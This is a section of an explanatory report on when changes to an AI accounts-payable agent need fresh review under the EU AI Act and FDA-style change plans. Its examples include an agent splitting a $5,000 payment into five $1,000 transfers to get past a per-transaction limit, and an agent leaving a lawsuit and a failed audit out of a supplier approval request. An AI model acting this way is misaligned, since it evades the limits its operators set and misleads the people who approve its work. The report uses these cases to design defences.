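Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* covers systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The recital describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. The assistant's notes might fit that description. The developer's prompt edits and a supplier's tool updates fit it less well, but under the wording of Article 3 a provider could still plan for them in the first assessment.

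For most of the listed uses, including employment and education, a new assessment is less demanding because providers assess their own systems without an outside body. CERRE adds that, under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. It left the definition of substantial modification unchanged.

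A high-risk system in use before the relevant date generally falls under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives some companies a reason to avoid improving their systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned changes. The manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Without one, it might have to apply for approval each time it improved the software. Jones Day's *FDA Issues Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Modifications* (2024) describes the final guidance of December 2024, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) describes a version issued in August 2025.

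The FDA (2024) recommends that a plan include three things:

1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. The guidance originally concerned machine learning, but the final version covers AI in medical devices more generally (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*).

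The controller could approve a similar plan for the assistant. One entry might let the developer change how the assistant reads invoices, but not give it access to new data or tools. Before each release, the developer would test the new version on 500 past invoices, and it would have to read at least 490 correctly. The entry would name the main risk, such as mistaking a credit note for an invoice, and explain how to restore the previous version.

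The plan also has to limit repeated attempts. A version with a true accuracy of 97% has about an 11% chance of passing this test by luck. If the developer tries five such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. The developer should record failed attempts and include some new invoices in each test.

### Where the comparison with agents is weak

A device manufacturer plans most changes to its device, but the assistant also changes when an outside company updates a tool or a stranger sends an email. Nobody can describe those changes in advance. A plan can list the kinds of tool update that the company running the assistant will accept, but that company often learns about an update only after it has happened.

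Software that does one fixed job is also easier to test. If a device measures something on a scan, the manufacturer can compare its measurements with those of specialists. An agent may take a different series of actions each time, and an attacker may choose the cases on which it fails. Tests on past invoices are therefore better evidence of an agent's ordinary accuracy than of its resistance to fraud.

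Approved changes to one part can harm another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. Its provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses the scores to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The alarm system hasn't changed, but it may perform worse because the new scores are unlike those its provider tested it on. A better invoice reader could also make the assistant less reliable if another component depends on how the old one reported uncertainty.

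General-purpose agents pose a more basic problem, because nobody has assessed them for a particular purpose. CERRE points out that such an agent might enter a high-risk area by itself, for example while doing a broader task inside a company's systems. The Act's rule about new purposes is meant mainly for cases where somebody decides to use the system in a new way. The accounts-payable assistant fits the rule better because it has one defined job. If the personnel department started using it to rank job applicants, the company would have changed its purpose, even if nobody had edited the prompt.

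The European Commission says that the AI Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to agents, although agents aren't a separate category under the Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the Act lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies for which outside assessors can seek official designation.

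This guidance makes it fairly clear that EU law covers agents, but a company also needs to know which edits to a prompt or memory require a new assessment. CERRE reports that in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on modifications. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and don't count, and suggests sorting changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the people responsible. Under this scheme, a change to human oversight could matter, and so could a new system prompt that unlocked new abilities.

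### A review rule

The controller can combine these ideas with the limits on authority and information. Whenever something changes, the company goes through these steps and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the model, the gate, the labelling, the agent's purpose or its accountable owner changes, reopen the whole review.
2. If the change permits something the harness used to refuse, ask the controller to approve it.
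3. If the change only removes permissions, log it.
4. If the approved plan covers the change, run the tests in the plan and log the results.
5. Otherwise, ask the controller.

The gate is the part of the harness that allows or blocks each action. A change to the gate reopens the review because every other limit depends on it. In the system by Qin and colleagues, the operator must sign any update that makes the check on actions less strict, even if the written ceiling stays the same. But a company shouldn't leave a known security hole open while it waits for a full review. It can suspend payments, install the fix, test that the gate still blocks forbidden payments, and finish the review afterwards.

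Changes to labelling belong in the same group because they can change what a rule permits without changing its text. Suppose a rule bars untrusted data from setting the account number for a payment. If the harness starts to label all emails from registered suppliers as trusted, a fraudster who takes over a supplier's mailbox can supply the number under the same rule the controller approved.

A change of model should also reopen the review, though the reason is less obvious because the gate treats every model alike. A new model may make more errors within the limits, and it may propose actions that expose faults in the gate that the old model never triggered. The company has to repeat the tests of behaviour and reconsider whether the limits are still low enough, but it doesn't have to repeat other parts of the review, such as proving that the gate compares account numbers correctly.

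Changes to settings need the same scrutiny as changes to code. In CERRE's hiring example, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust how an AI system scores applicants and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk to applicants may change. Similarly, raising the assistant's payment limit on a settings page widens what it can do, so the change needs the controller's approval.

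### Ten changes to the assistant

These are ten changes that could happen to the assistant, sorted by the rule:

| Change | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A supplier leaves the register and the harness deletes its grant | Log |
| The controller lowers the payment limit | Log |
| The assistant saves notes on forty suppliers | Test, once a week with the current notes |
| The developer adds the discount rule to the prompt | Test |
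| The developer installs the credit-note skill, which needs no new access | Read the text and test |
| A sub-agent takes over supplier look-ups with permission only to read | Test |
| The payment tool gains a field for a copy address | Ask the controller |
| The roofer needs one payment | Ask the controller |
| The host replaces the model | Reopen the review |
| The harness starts to trust emails from registered suppliers | Reopen the review |

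The company logs two changes, tests four, asks the controller about two and reopens the review for two. Testing those four assumes the plan covers those kinds of change. The list deliberately includes every outcome, so its proportions aren't typical of a real month, when most changes would probably be notes and small edits.

Simpler rules do worse on the same list. If the company repeated the review whenever a digest of the configuration, permissions and model version changed, it would need ten reviews, or 49 if each supplier note counted separately. If it checked only whether the written limits had widened, it would ask about the copy address and the roofer but miss the new model and the new labelling. Testing with ordinary invoices would probably miss the copy address, because those invoices give the assistant no reason to fill it in.

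Small changes can also add up, so the developer should compare every version with the one the controller approved, not just the previous one. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to companies' work. The controller might reopen the review every six months or after twenty tested changes, whichever comes first.

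### When the buyer can't see inside the agent

The company might buy a finished accounts-payable agent instead of building one. According to *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, a blog post from the analyst firm Forrester, the buyer doesn't control the agent's code, prompts or tests, and receives claims about its behaviour without evidence of how the agent produces it. The buyer therefore can't apply a review rule that depends on noticing a new prompt or model.

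It can still set limits wherever the agent has to use the company's own systems:

| What the company wants to limit | What it can do from outside |
|---|---|
| Who receives money | Check each account against the register in its own payment gateway |
| How much it pays | Count the total paid against each invoice in the gateway |
| What the agent can read | Give it a separate account with narrow permissions and an expiry date |
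| Where the data goes next | Little, except withhold data or rely on a contract |
| Which notes affect a payment | Nothing directly; treat every value the agent supplies as untrusted |
| Changes of model or prompt | Require notice in the contract and repeat tests regularly |

Forrester describes an agent with a limit of $1,000 per transaction that makes a $5,000 payment as five $1,000 transfers, each of which passes the check. Forrester calls such cases unsolved, but it also describes a solution to this one, in which the company's software ties payments to an invoice and allows only one payment process per invoice. This works without knowing the agent's prompt or plan. The invoice number has to match the company's own records, because otherwise the agent could invent five invoices.

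Other failures are harder to prevent from outside. In another of Forrester's examples, an agent asks a manager to approve a supplier and mentions its low price and fast delivery, but leaves out a lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The approval step works correctly, but the manager decides on incomplete information. The company can reduce this risk by having its own software add the supplier's legal and audit records to every request, but that software can't add facts that only the agent has found.

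Limits on information are also weaker. If the agent runs on its seller's computers, the buyer can't see whether bank details remain in the agent's memory or reach another customer's session. It is safest to assume that anything the agent reads may reach the seller. The buyer could let the agent refer to suppliers by number and have the payment gateway look up the bank details, so the agent never receives them.

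Since the buyer may not know when the agent changes, the agent's approval should expire on a fixed date. The controller might renew it every three months after repeating the tests on a mix of old and new invoices. If the seller replaced the model the day after a test, the buyer could use an untested version for almost three months, so the payment limit should be low enough to make that risk acceptable.

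Under the 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, if a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, that provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with their suppliers about the information they need, except with suppliers of free, open-source tools. CERRE notes that the Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies another provider's system to tell that provider.

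None of these duties is likely to help with an accounts-payable agent, since it probably isn't high-risk. The controller would have to negotiate for notice of model changes, a list of the agent's tools and permission to test it, preferably before the company signs the contract.
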